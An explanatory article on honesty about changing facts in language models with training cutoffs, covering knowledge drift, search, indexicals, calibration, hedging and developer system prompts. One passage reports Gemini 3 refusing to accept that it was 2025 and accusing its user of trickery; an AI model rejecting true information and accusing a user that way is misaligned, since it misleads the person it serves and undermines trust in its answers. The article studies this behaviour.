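# Honesty about changing facts in language models with a training cutoff

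## Frozen models and facts that change

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A developer trains it on a large body of writing that ends at some date, and people then use the finished model for months or years while officeholders, prices, laws and records change. Honesty about changing facts is the problem of how the model should speak about things that may have changed since that date: whether it should assert an answer, hedge it, or revise it when someone brings news.

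### Where a model's facts come from

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that together determine which words it predicts will come next. During training, software shows the model a passage, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more probable. After training on text in which A is prime minister, the model is more likely to predict A than other names after the words "the prime minister is". The fact has no separate entry that an engineer could later look up and overwrite.

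Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how this tilt develops. They continued training partly trained versions of an open model called OLMo and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, that could not have appeared in its earlier training data. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability of the right completion jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. The model accumulated knowledge through many such jumps, each partly lost. Repeating an identical passage ten times raised the probability more than training on ten paraphrases, but the gain also faded faster, and the two methods ended at a similar level. The researchers suggest that this pattern of gain and partial loss explains why models do badly on facts that few texts mention.

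Training gives dates no special treatment and shuffles the passages, so an article from 2019 can follow one from 2024. *MuLan* (2024), a study of facts that change, points out that a fact whose answer changes over time may therefore look to the model much like a fact with several answers at once. For example, a country that has had three prime ministers in ten years may resemble a country with three official languages.

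A model's weights don't contain information that its training text lacked. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which models were trained from scratch on Polish print from 1800 to 1918. The largest of them needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for vocabulary from after 1918 than for vocabulary of the period (more bits mean worse prediction), while modern Polish models showed no such difference. An ordinary commercial model has the same kind of cutoff, but much closer to the present.

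A model's *training cutoff* is the date, as stated by its developer, after which its training data contains no text. Some developers also give an earlier date. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025, which is its training cutoff, but Anthropic's *Choosing a model* describes the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. The January date is Anthropic's judgement of when coverage starts to thin, and tests by outsiders can give a date different from both.

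### Why the weights stay fixed

A model's weights normally do not change after release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises customers that the company does not update the weights behind an existing model name and that any new version ships under a new name. Businesses that build on a model want its behavior to stay the same.

Keeping a model current by training it on each week's news is also technically difficult, because continued training often causes "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning damages what the model could already do. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) compare current models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories and so is limited to the immediate context. Researchers, including Behrouz and Mirrokni, are working on remedies, but Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026,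 still describes deployed models as largely static, with a fixed knowledge cutoff.

Some models are exceptions because they are retrained often. Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, retrains the assistant's model, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can go out as often as every five hours. But the training signal is whether programmers keep the model's edits or complain about them. This can improve coding habits, but there is little reason to expect it to teach the model facts such as who won an election.

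The *gap* is the time between a model's training cutoff and the moment someone asks it a question, so it grows every day the model is in use. Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists a training cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026, which makes the gap about two months at release. According to the same page, the model will not be retired before 1 September 2027, when the gap will be at least fourteen months. The page also lists Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and cheaper model whose training text ends in July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* A customer who chose Haiku for its price in September 2026 was using a model whose latest information was more than a year old.

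### What context and search can supply

A model with frozen weights can still give up-to-date answers, because its answers also depend on its *context*, the text it receives at the time of use. Context includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and any documents that a search tool retrieves, none of which changes the weights. A line giving today's date or a news report from this morning can supply information that was not available during training.

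*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) measured how much search results help. On 26 April 2023 the researchers asked a range of models about current affairs without search, and none exceeded 15 per cent accuracy on questions about fast-changing or recent facts. They then ran each question through Google and pasted the results into the prompt in chronological order, with sources and dates. Across all questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 32.6 percentage points under lenient scoring and by 49.0 under strict scoring, which gave no credit to a reply containing any invented detail. Those models are long obsolete, but pasting dated evidence into the context is still the usual remedy.

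Search is only a partial solution. Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an organisation's administrator can disable it even for a model that supports it. The model, or the software around it, must also recognise when a question calls for a search, and this is often not obvious from the wording. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers required intervention. The question did not include a word such as "now" or "latest". The model applied outdated American standards, which had higher, less protective thresholds, and expressed no doubt. The European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, after the model's training data had probably ended, which Pęzik and colleagues place at October 2023.

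### Facts by how they change

A *time-indexed fact* is one that holds at some times and not at others. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, give the idea a precise form. A fact is a pair of an entity and a relation, such as the United States and its head of government, together with a timeline of holders, each with a start date and an end date. Write $a(t)$ for the holder at time $t$, $c$ for the model's cutoff and $n$ for the present. The fact has drifted if

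$$a(c) \neq a(n).$$

Under this definition, whether a fact has drifted depends only on the world. A fact can drift even if the model never learned it, and a model can be wrong about a fact that hasn't changed. If a prime minister lost office and regained it within the gap, the fact of who holds the office has not drifted, because the definition compares only the start and end of the gap.

A *dated claim* names the time it is about, as in "in June 2025 the prime minister was A", and if it is true, it stays true. "The prime minister is A" is about whatever time it is said or written, so it can be true when a journalist writes it and false when a model repeats it. This shift causes much of the trouble with old training text.

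Some facts don't need a date because they never change. Vu and colleagues sorted their questions partly by how quickly the answers change, and their never-changing class includes the breed of dog for which Queen Elizabeth II was famous. The number of vehicle models that Tesla offers is a slow-changing fact, which typically holds for several years. The latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game prize, is a fast-changing fact, which typically holds for a year or less. A question can also move from one class to another. When they wrote the question of how long Elon Musk had been married to his current spouse, it had no valid answer because he wasn't married, but it would become a fast-changing question if he remarried.

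Speed leaves out whether anyone could see the change coming. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, went through well-known test sets for language models and found reference answers that had since expired. Some had expired on schedule: the next Winter Olympics were due in Beijing according to one test set, and by 2025 the answer was Milan. Others had changed at irregular intervals, among them the name of the Attorney General for England and Wales. A third group followed larger and less predictable shifts, as when South Africa displaced Nigeria as the largest economy in Africa. (A model that gave the up-to-date answer to any of these would lose the mark.)

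A model without access to news can often infer scheduled changes but not unscheduled ones. If it knows that the Winter Games take place every four years, and the context supplies the date, it can work out that Beijing's turn as host has passed. It can't work out in the same way that a minister has resigned over a scandal. A prime minister can be replaced on schedule or unexpectedly, since elections often follow a calendar but deaths, party revolts and coalition collapses do not.

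People often ask chat assistants about facts that change. Pletenev and colleagues built a dataset from questions that users had asked a chat assistant, and most of these had answers that could change. To balance the set, the team generated 1,449 more questions with stable answers.

### The prime minister in November 2026

A model might have a training cutoff of 30 June 2025. Its training text says that A is prime minister of a certain country, so its weights favour that name. A user asks who the prime minister is 17 months later, on 30 November 2026. The model has no search tool, and in the simplest version of this case, nothing in its context helps answer the question. A may still be in office. If not, the successor is B, whose appointment isn't mentioned in the training text.

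The model could reply flatly, "The prime minister is A." It could give only the dated claim about June 2025, which is safe but only partly answers the question. A *hedge* is wording that gives an answer and marks its uncertainty or its date, as in "A was prime minister in mid-2025, though that may have changed." *Abstention* means declining to answer, as in "I don't know who holds the office now." Vu and colleagues observed both. Replies from ChatGPT and GPT-4 often began "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021", and GPT-4 refused to answer 60 per cent of the fast-changing questions, against 16 per cent for ChatGPT. Under the strict scoring, a reply with such a warning earned credit only if the fact had evidently not changed. That rule is harsh, because it helps users to know that an answer may be out of date.

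How firm the wording should be depends on how likely A is to still be prime minister after the 17 months, which past turnover in the office can help to estimate. The standard for judging such wording is *calibration*, or how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims are true. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it makes claims with 80 per cent confidence. The dated and undated versions of a claim can call for different levels of confidence. A model may be justified in being nearly certain that A was prime minister in June 2025, but not that A is still prime minister in November 2026.

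Four things can go wrong in this case, and they call for different repairs.

The model may name the wrong person, either someone who left office before the cutoff or someone who never held it. Such an answer would already have been wrong on the day of the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues found examples in Meta's Llama 2, for which they used a cutoff of September 2022. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Tuchel, who had left before that cutoff. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva it named Bilić, who is not in the recorded list of coaches. That list may be incomplete, so his absence does not prove that the model made up the answer. Both kinds of wrong answer read equally fluently, but a simple classifier could tell them apart using the models' internal activations. Across six models, it separated former holders from unrecorded names with scores between 0.89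 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A second error is to treat an old fact as current. The model recalls the fact correctly, but the fact has since changed. When Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama 2 who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it answered Wolf, who was governor in September 2022, but by 2024 the governor was Shapiro. The model needed either information about the change or a way to allow for the possibility of one, and better recall would have provided neither.

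The model may also misjudge today's date. If nothing in the context gives the date and the model proceeds as if it were August 2025, its information seems two months old instead of seventeen, and an unqualified answer seems reasonable. The error can go unnoticed because A may still be in office. Researchers can detect it indirectly. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), for example, uses the verb tense a model predicts after a phrase like "In 2025 there".

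Finally, the model may reject true news. A user writes that B became prime minister in March 2026, and the model insists that A still holds the office or accuses the user of making it up. The old fact in its weights overrides the new one in its context. Something close to this happened in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model had trained on data only through 2024 and had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it would not accept that it was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it could reach live information. Other users replied with similar stories, some about the identity of political leaders, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Believing every such message would not solve the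 problem, because users also report things that never happened.

None of these errors need involve dishonesty, because a false answer is dishonest only if it misrepresents what the speaker takes to be true. Theories of honest assertion refine this distinction. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

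## What honesty requires of a statement about the present

When a model answers "A is prime minister" in November 2026, the answer could be about November 2026 or about the period that its training text describes. We have to settle which it is before we can judge whether the model is speaking honestly.

### Claims with and without a time in them

Words such as "now" and "today" are indexicals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* defines these as expressions whose content varies from one context of use to another. It also lists verb tenses as possible indexicals, and the "is" in "A is prime minister" works much like "now".

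Philosophers disagree about whether the time of speaking is part of the proposition, which is the claim a sentence expresses rather than its wording. Temporalists hold that "A is prime minister" expresses the same proposition whenever anyone says it, and that this proposition is true at some times and false at others. Eternalists hold that the time of speaking is part of the proposition. On their view, someone who says the sentence on 30 June 2025 expresses the proposition that A is prime minister on 30 June 2025, which, if true, is always true. Someone who says the same sentence in November 2026 expresses a different proposition.

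Temporalism fits the way people talk about belief. If Maria thought in 2025 that A was prime minister and has heard nothing since, it is natural to say that she still believes the same thing. Eternalism fits the way people talk about disagreement. Someone who said "A is prime minister" in 2025 and someone who says "A is not prime minister" in 2026 don't contradict each other, which is odd if one of them asserts exactly what the other denies. (The temporalist can reply that two speakers contradict each other only if they are talking about the same time.)

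Both views judge the model's reply by the facts on the day it gives the reply, so they agree on whether it is true. But eternalism gives the more useful description of how an old fact goes wrong. The training text supported a claim about June 2025, the model asserted a claim about November 2026, and the step from one to the other needs an extra premise, that A stayed in office. This premise is the *persistence assumption*, the default belief that what was true when last observed is still true. With $c$ for the cutoff and $n$ for the present, and leaving out the small chance that A first took office in between,

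$$P(\text{A in office at } n) \approx P(\text{A in office at } c) \times P(\text{A in office at } n \mid \text{A in office at } c).$$

A model that is 99 per cent sure that A was prime minister in June 2025, and gives A an 80 per cent chance of staying in office until November 2026, should be about 79 per cent sure that A is prime minister now. Nearly all of its doubt comes from the time that has passed since June 2025.

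### Whose "now"?

A user might still defend the unqualified answer by saying that the model's "is" refers to the time of its training text, just as "is" in an old newspaper refers to the day it was printed. Philosophers have studied a similar question about recorded messages since answering machines were in wide use.

The standard theory of indexicals, from the philosopher David Kaplan, gives each indexical a rule that picks out its referent from the context of use. "I" refers to the speaker or writer, "here" to the place and "now" to the time. Michaelson, in *Shifty Characters*, gives the example "I am hungry now", written at 4:45pm on 16 August 2011, which is true if the writer was hungry at that minute. Speakers are always where they are when they speak, so under these rules "I am here now" is always true and "I am not here now" is always false. Yet a caller who hears "I am not here now"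 from an answering machine usually learns something true. Sidelle (1991), in *The Answering Machine Paradox*, pointed out that the puzzle arises even without the word "now", since a present-tense verb already indicates the time of utterance. A recording of "A is prime minister" would raise it too.

Sidelle suggested that people who record a message are arranging to make an utterance later. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane destroys the plane when the bomb explodes, even if they are thousands of miles away by then. Similarly, the owner of an answering machine speaks when it plays the message. Stefano Predelli proposed instead that "now" refers to whatever time the speaker intends listeners to use in interpreting it. Connolly (2017), in *I'm Here Now, But I Won't Be Here When You Get This*, points out an awkward consequence: a speaker who intended "now" to refer to 1971 would succeed. In a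 related proposal, "now" refers to whatever time an ideally informed and attentive audience would take it to mean. Bianchi (2013), in *How to do things with recorded words*, defends a weaker version of the view based on the speaker's intention, meant to cover delayed messages without letting words refer to just anything.

A postcard that reads "It is beautiful here now" is about the day of writing, so "now" doesn't always refer to the time when a message is played back or read. Michaelson concludes that each medium has its own conventions. Connolly defends Kaplan's original rule, noting that "now" in letters, emails and podcasts usually refers to the time of production, and explains the answering machine as a game of make-believe in which the owner is speaking live to the caller. Even two handwritten notes can differ. In *On Detonating* (Radulescu 2025), a note on an office door reading "I'm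 not in right now" is about whenever a student reads it, while a note left at home, "It's raining now, so I'm not biking to work", is about the morning it was written.

The software composes its reply in November 2026, seconds after the user asks the question, and the user reads it the same day. The theories that disagree about postcards therefore agree here that "now" is the reader's present. Their dispute would matter if the reply were a recording, since under the postcard convention an unqualified "A is prime minister" would then be a true statement about June 2025. Predelli's theory requires a speaker with intentions, which a model may lack. If the developer's intentions or the user's expectations stand in for them, those also concern the present.

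*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes and rejects a proposal by the philosopher Steffen Koch that names in a model's output refer through chains of communication leading back to the people who wrote the training text. Even if Koch is right, it doesn't follow that the model's "now" refers to the time when the training text was written, because "now", unlike a name, doesn't keep its referent as it passes from speaker to speaker. The model's "A" could refer to the politician whom a journalist wrote about in 2025 while its "is" refers to November 2026.

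Conventions can change. Michaelson thinks they arise when people repeatedly need to coordinate and one regular usage catches on, and Radulescu allows that speakers may try out new uses of "now" for new means of communication. But users would probably struggle to develop a convention of reading every present-tense reply as a statement about the world as of the model's cutoff, because cutoffs differ between models, many users don't know them, and a model with a search tool uses the same tense to report this morning's news.

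The recording puzzle does return when someone keeps a reply. A company may generate an answer once and show it to customers for a year, or an employee may paste it into a report. Readers may then have no way to tell whether the present tense refers to the time of writing or the time of reading, unless the claim is dated.

Some philosophers would object that this discussion assumes the output means something. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that it does not, and rejects the view that something else can take the place of a speaker's intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) holds that chatbot utterances express propositions and can be true or false. These positions differ less in practice than they appear to, because even the sceptical paper grants that people can acquire true beliefs from the output, and if so, they can also acquire false ones.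 The dispute bears much more on whether a model can lie than on whether it can leave a user with a false belief about who governs the country.

### Lies, misleading truths and careless claims

On the usual definition, people lie when they assert something they believe to be false. Many philosophers add that they must intend to deceive. Sidelle describes a borderline case in which someone at home runs for the phone but reaches it too late, so the answering machine plays "I'm not here now" to the caller. The message is false, but Sidelle calls it misspeaking rather than lying. A model that names A in November 2026 because it has seen no later news is in a similar position. Its statement may be false, but it doesn't contradict anything the model believes.

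The case changes if a search result in the model's context reports that B took office in March 2026. If the model accepts that report, answering "A" would be a lie. Answering "A became prime minister in 2023" might be true, but it would mislead the user into concluding that A still governs. Some philosophers regard misleading as less bad than lying because listeners draw the false conclusion themselves. That seems a weak excuse here, since the user asked a plain question and had no reason to check the reply for evasions.

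Negligence is asserting something without taking reasonable care over whether it is true. A model is negligent in this sense if its context gives today's date and it has a search tool, but it answers from memory without qualification. This isn't lying, but it would be fair to complain about a person at an information desk who did the same. Responsibility is harder to assign for a model than for a person, because an administrator may have switched off search or the developer may have trained the model to sound sure.

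A single false answer does not prove dishonesty or carelessness. Miscalibration is a property of many answers taken together, and a model can be miscalibrated about officeholders even if every statement accurately reports its internal estimate.

To accuse a model of lying, one needs some account of what it believes. Ren and colleagues needed one to measure honesty separately from accuracy. The most practical account looks at behaviour. A model believes that A is prime minister if it gives that answer under many wordings, gives it when nothing rewards a different answer, and relies on it elsewhere, for instance by naming A when asked who will represent the country at a summit. Another approach looks for a signal inside the model, as Elbadry and colleagues did with their classifier for wrong answers. However, a classifier's success doesn't prove that the model itself uses the information when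 it chooses its words. A more sceptical reader can treat "belief" as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour and lose little of what follows. (Altering a model's weights to change one answer raises the further question of whether the result counts as a belief.)

Any such test for a time-indexed fact has to vary the date. One could ask the model who was prime minister in June 2025, who is prime minister now (giving it the current date), and who will be prime minister in 2040. If its confidence in A falls as the date moves away from the cutoff, it makes sense to credit the model with separate beliefs about separate times. If it names A just as firmly for 2040, it is better described as associating the office with a name, without any date attached. Such a model can hardly lie about the present, because it has no particular view about the present to misreport. Its fault is that it makes a claim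 about November 2026 without considering what could have happened by then.

### Four ways to answer

Suppose that in the running example the context supplies today's date but no news.

"The prime minister is A" commits the model to A being in office on the day of the question. It also implies that the model has current information, since people who answer a question without qualification usually do. The reply can therefore mislead even when it is true, because the user has no hint that the information is 17 months old and may not check it when they should. The unqualified present tense is still right for facts that rarely change, such as "Paris is the capital of France".

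The statement "In June 2025 the prime minister was A" is a claim only about June 2025, but users may infer more from it. Because they asked about today, they may conclude that A is still prime minister. Or the past tense may suggest to them that A has since left office, just as "my brother was a dentist in 2025" suggests that he no longer is one. The model can prevent most of this confusion by explaining the date: "My information ends in June 2025, when A was prime minister."

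If the model answers "It is probably still A", it means roughly that, on the model's evidence, A is more likely than not to be in office. B's appointment would not make that judgement wrong, just as rain does not refute a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain. This standard is fair to the model, but it makes careless answers hard to detect, because a bad habit shows up only in a record of many answers. "Probably" is also vague, and people use it for anything from 55 to 95 per cent.

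Replacing a hedging word with a number helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about officeholders and states 80 per cent confidence in each answer. Fifty questions concern secure offices, and it gets 49 of those right. The other fifty concern shaky coalitions, and it gets 31 right. With 80 correct answers, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its stated confidence was much too low for the secure offices and much too high for the coalitions. To hedge honestly, a model needs to be calibrated within each kind of fact as well as overall.

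Answering "I don't know who holds the office now" usually misleads listeners, although it seems the safest course and is defensible on any strict standard of knowledge. They take it to mean that the model has nothing useful to offer, when it has a name, a date and some idea of how long prime ministers last. If the model gives A an 80 per cent chance of still being in office, "I have no idea" misreports its confidence, just as an overconfident answer does. Abstention makes better sense when the model also cannot recall who held the office in June 2025, or when the user would put the name straight into a legal document.

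These forms are easy to combine. A good reply might be, "A was prime minister in June 2025, when my information ends. An election was due in early 2026, so this may have changed." This reply gives no number, but the reason for doubt may help the user more than a number would, because the user may well remember how the election went.

### What developers ask for

Developers put some of these choices in writing, most specifically in the system prompts for Anthropic's Claude models. A system prompt is the text a developer places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an English prompt on a page with an Indonesian title, dates from 9 November 2026. It gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff. It tells the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would if talking to someone from the current date, which the software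 fills in.

The instruction tells the model to imagine a person who has spent the five months since May at a remote research station. That person would give the boiling point of water without a warning. Asked about the prime minister, they would say who held the office when they left, and might ask how the summer's election had gone. This is a good comparison because it implies that caution should depend on how likely a fact is to have changed.

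The prompt is more explicit about current officeholders. Claude should give its most recent information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated and point to web search. Claude is not required to estimate whether the officeholder is still in place. A model that followed only this instruction could therefore give the same warning about a secure monarch and a fragile coalition government, which the informed person from May would not do.

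The same rule covers models with different gaps between their cutoff and the present. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), updated on the same day, has nearly identical wording but a cutoff at the end of January. On that day the gap was just over nine months for Opus 4.7 and just over five for Opus 5. Any extra caution in the older model has to come from its own comparison of its cutoff with the current date. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September, adds that Claude should say so when it states a name or figure it can't verify, and should admit ignorance rather than guess when it has no real basis for one. This addresses invented answers, which a warning like "this may be outdated" would only disguise, because it implies that the answer was once correct.

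There is some tension within these prompts. They tell Claude to mention its cutoff only when relevant, but also to say so wherever its knowledge could be superseded. Taken literally, the second instruction covers the population of every town and the price of every product. The Opus 5 prompt also wants disclaimers to be brief, with most of the reply on the main answer, so the model has to judge which possible changes matter to the user. (The prompts have a further rule, that Claude should neither confirm nor deny later events it can't verify.)

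Anthropic sometimes adds facts from after the training cutoff to a model's prompt. In the Opus 5 prompt, it reports that it suspended access to two other models on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls and restored it on 1 July. It explains that Claude knows of these events only from this notice and that things may have changed since, so Claude should look for newer information when it can search. According to the blogger Simon Willison, an earlier Claude model would deny that Donald Trump was president, so Anthropic put a correction in its prompt, then dropped it for Opus 4.7 because that model's knowledge ran to January 2026.

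Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompts give Claude the current date on the company's website and in its mobile apps, but that updates to them do not apply to the API, which other businesses use to build on the model. Those businesses have to supply the date and any rule about old facts themselves.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty in its opening account of risks as a way to reduce the impact of mistakes in carrying out a task, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. It also lists giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. On this reasoning, a hedge matters most where an outdated answer would do the most damage. That priority is sensible, but it leaves out part of what honesty requires, since a model can misrepresent the basis for an answer about a football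 coach as easily as for one about a drug. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### Do routine disclaimers tell anyone anything?

A natural objection to all this hedging is that users stop reading it. Stock openings about the cutoff, like those in Vu and colleagues' tests, put the same words in front of good and bad answers alike. The objection has a simple mathematical form. Let $D$ be the event that a reply carries a disclaimer. If the model adds one to everything, then

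$$P(\text{outdated} \mid D) = P(\text{outdated}),$$

and a user who sees the disclaimer has learned nothing about this answer in particular.

Suppose that a model hedges selectively and that 100 of its 1,000 answers are outdated. It can't identify the outdated answers individually, so it adds warnings to answers about the kinds of fact that tend to change. The warnings cover 90 of the outdated answers and 180 of the 900 sound ones. A third of the 270 answers with warnings are outdated, compared with about 1.4 per cent of the 730 without (10 answers). These invented figures illustrate why a hedge should vary with the fact. Users can check the answers with warnings and reasonably rely on most of the others.

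A constant notice still has some value despite this objection. It teaches newcomers that models have cutoffs, although they need to learn this only once. Anthropic has a general warning of this kind on its help pages, where it doesn't take up space in every reply. A disclaimer that includes the date is more useful, because the user may know what has happened since. Somebody who reads "as of June 2025" and remembers an election that autumn can tell that the answer needs checking, even if the model attaches the same phrase to everything.

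Once users learn that the model warns them about changeable facts, they will assume that an answer without a warning is safe. Selective hedging therefore makes the ten outdated answers in the example more misleading, a further problem that blanket disclaimers avoid. Llama 3.1's outdated reply about blood lead in factory workers had no such warning. A rule to hedge facts that may have changed protects users only if the model recognises which of its facts can change.

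## Why models give outdated answers

A model whose training text ends in June 2025 can't have read about an appointment in March 2026. That explains many outdated answers, but not all. Suppose A had instead replaced Z as prime minister in January 2025. The last five months of training text would name A, but the model might still answer "Z", because most of what it read about the office dates from Z's time.

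### How an older answer outweighs a newer one

Training rewards a model for predicting every passage it sees, whatever the passage's age. Suppose the training data contains 1,200 sentences that begin "The prime minister is", of which 900 continue with Z and 300 with A. If nothing else in the passages separates the two groups, the model's average error is smallest when it gives Z a probability of 75 per cent and A 25 per cent. It will then usually answer "Z".

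Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer and $t$ for the date of a passage. A model that never sees dates learns

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, t),$$

which is an average over all the dates the passage could have come from, weighted by how much relevant text each date supplied. Someone asking about the present wants $P(y \mid x, t)$ for a single date.

Real passages contain clues to their date, such as the name of another minister or a mention of an election campaign, but explicit dates are scarce. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found that about 3.9 per cent of the sentences in their news collection mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1 per cent mentioned the year the article was published. A question as short as "Who is the prime minister?" contains no clue to its date.

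It is hard to predict which period will get the most weight. Collections hold more recent documents than old ones, because the web keeps growing and people revise old pages, so Dhingra and colleagues worried about too little coverage of the distant past. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, suspect that the latest facts have too little coverage. Both could be right. A collection may hold plenty of articles from its final year and still contain little about a prime minister appointed in its final months, because people keep writing about a prime minister for years. Old facts may also benefit from repetition in encyclopedias and teaching materials, which is one explanation *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) offers for its results on a French trivia set. Models scored best on historical and timeless questions and worse on questions about the 2000s to the 2020s, although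 several larger models lost little.

### Early measurements of the decay

Researchers first measured the simpler problem, which is how well models predict text written after their training data ends. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of models with the same design and training sets of the same size. One model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included material from 2018 and 2019. Both were tested on unseen documents from those two years. Their predictions were scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The perplexity of the model with the earlier cutoff was 6 per cent higher on one set of news articles, 8 per cent on abstracts of scientific papers and 16 per cent on a larger news set. These differences depend partly on how much of the comparison model's training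 data came from the test period, which was 35 per cent of documents for the larger news set and 6 per cent for the other.

The stale model's disadvantage grew as the test articles moved further from September 2017. It grew fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Making the stale model 60 per cent larger improved its predictions overall but did not slow the decay, and by late 2019 the smaller model trained on newer text made better predictions. Both models were tiny by today's standards, but there is no reason to expect a larger model to produce the name of someone who took office after its training text ended.

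Lazaridou and colleagues also wrote 438 questions about government officials in 2019 and tested models whose training text ended in different years from 2012 on. Accuracy fell substantially as the gap between the end of the training text and 2019 grew. Older training text did no harm when the answer was in the context. On questions about news articles from 2009, with the article supplied, a model trained to the end of 2008 scored the same as one trained to the end of 2009. Context also helped with words that were new or newly common in 2018 and 2019, such as "Novichok". The model with older training text predicted these words poorly the first time they appeared in an article (perplexity 695) but much better the second time (76), as long as the first mention was still in its context to copy.

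The general name for the problem is *temporal misalignment*, a mismatch between the period a model's training text describes and the period it is asked about. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured it on eight tasks in four areas: Twitter, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. They held the test period fixed, varied the period of the labelled training examples, and kept the amount of training data constant. If $S_{t' \to t}$ is the score of a model trained on period $t'$ and tested on period $t$, they computed

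$$D(t' \to t) = -(S_{t' \to t} - S_{t \to t}) \times \mathrm{sign}(t' - t).$$

The sign term puts losses from training text that is too old and text that is too new on one rising line. The slope of that line, which is the average number of points lost per period of mismatch, was 7.72 for guessing an American politician's party from a tweet and 0.26 for guessing how many stars a reviewer gave a restaurant.

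When trained on tweets from 2015, the party classifier scored 91.4 out of 100 on other tweets from that year but 48.4 on tweets from 2020, which is about what guessing between two parties would achieve. A classifier trained on tweets from 2020 scored 45.8 on those from 2015. The scores fell partly because Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the ratio had reversed by 2020. Further training on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised the 48.4 only to 50.8. Misalignment therefore includes changes in what words indicate, as well as expired facts. Lazaridou's questions are more direct evidence about officeholders.

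### Training with dates

If missing dates cause the averaging, an obvious remedy is to add dates to the training text. Dhingra and colleagues did this by putting a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each training passage. The model then learns $P(y \mid x, t)$, the probability of an answer $y$ given a question $x$ and a time $t$, and a user can ask about a particular year by supplying that year's prefix.

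"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" further trained versions of T5, an existing Google model, on news from 2010 to 2018. One version was trained on the news without dates, and another on the news with the year added before each text. A third approach used nine separate models, one for each year. To test them, the paper introduced TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements about facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for. Answers were scored out of 100 by their word overlap with the right answer.

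| Version | Parameters | Facts of 2010–18 | Facts of 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year prefix | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains are modest. They were larger in a bigger version of the model and absent in the smallest. The undated model tends to give whichever name was most prominent across the whole period, so its wrong answers can be too recent as well as outdated. Asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, it named Janet Yellen, whom Jerome Powell had already replaced. Asked who led the British government in 2011, it named Theresa May, who took office five years later. It did worst, relative to the yearly models, on answers that had held for less than five years.

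The year prefix did not let any version predict changes after 2018. The dated model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it was better at carrying forward facts that had stayed the same. It also became less confident as the year in the prefix moved further into the future, and its confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before. This is close to how an honest model should hedge. However, the prefix gives the date of an article, which isn't always the date of the events in it. For example, a 2018 article about the 2008 financial crisis would carry the prefix for 2018.

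*TiMoE* (2025) later implemented the same idea differently. It trains separate components on text from different time periods, and for a question with a given date it uses only the components whose training text comes from that date or earlier.

### Models that default to earlier years

Most models in use have no such prefix, and their answers can be older than the newest text they were trained on. Zhao and colleagues drew 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked the questions without mentioning a year and compared each reply with the correct answer for every year. Meta's Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its replies best matched the facts of 2019.

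The largest Llama 2 model scored 17.2 out of 100 against the answers for 2022, and 55.9 when each reply was scored against the year that matched it best. Choosing the best of 24 years raises any model's score, but the difference suggests that many of its wrong answers had once been right. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five examples of up-to-date answers, raised the 2022 score to 27.4. The model had therefore already learned some of the newer facts but didn't give them when asked the plain question.

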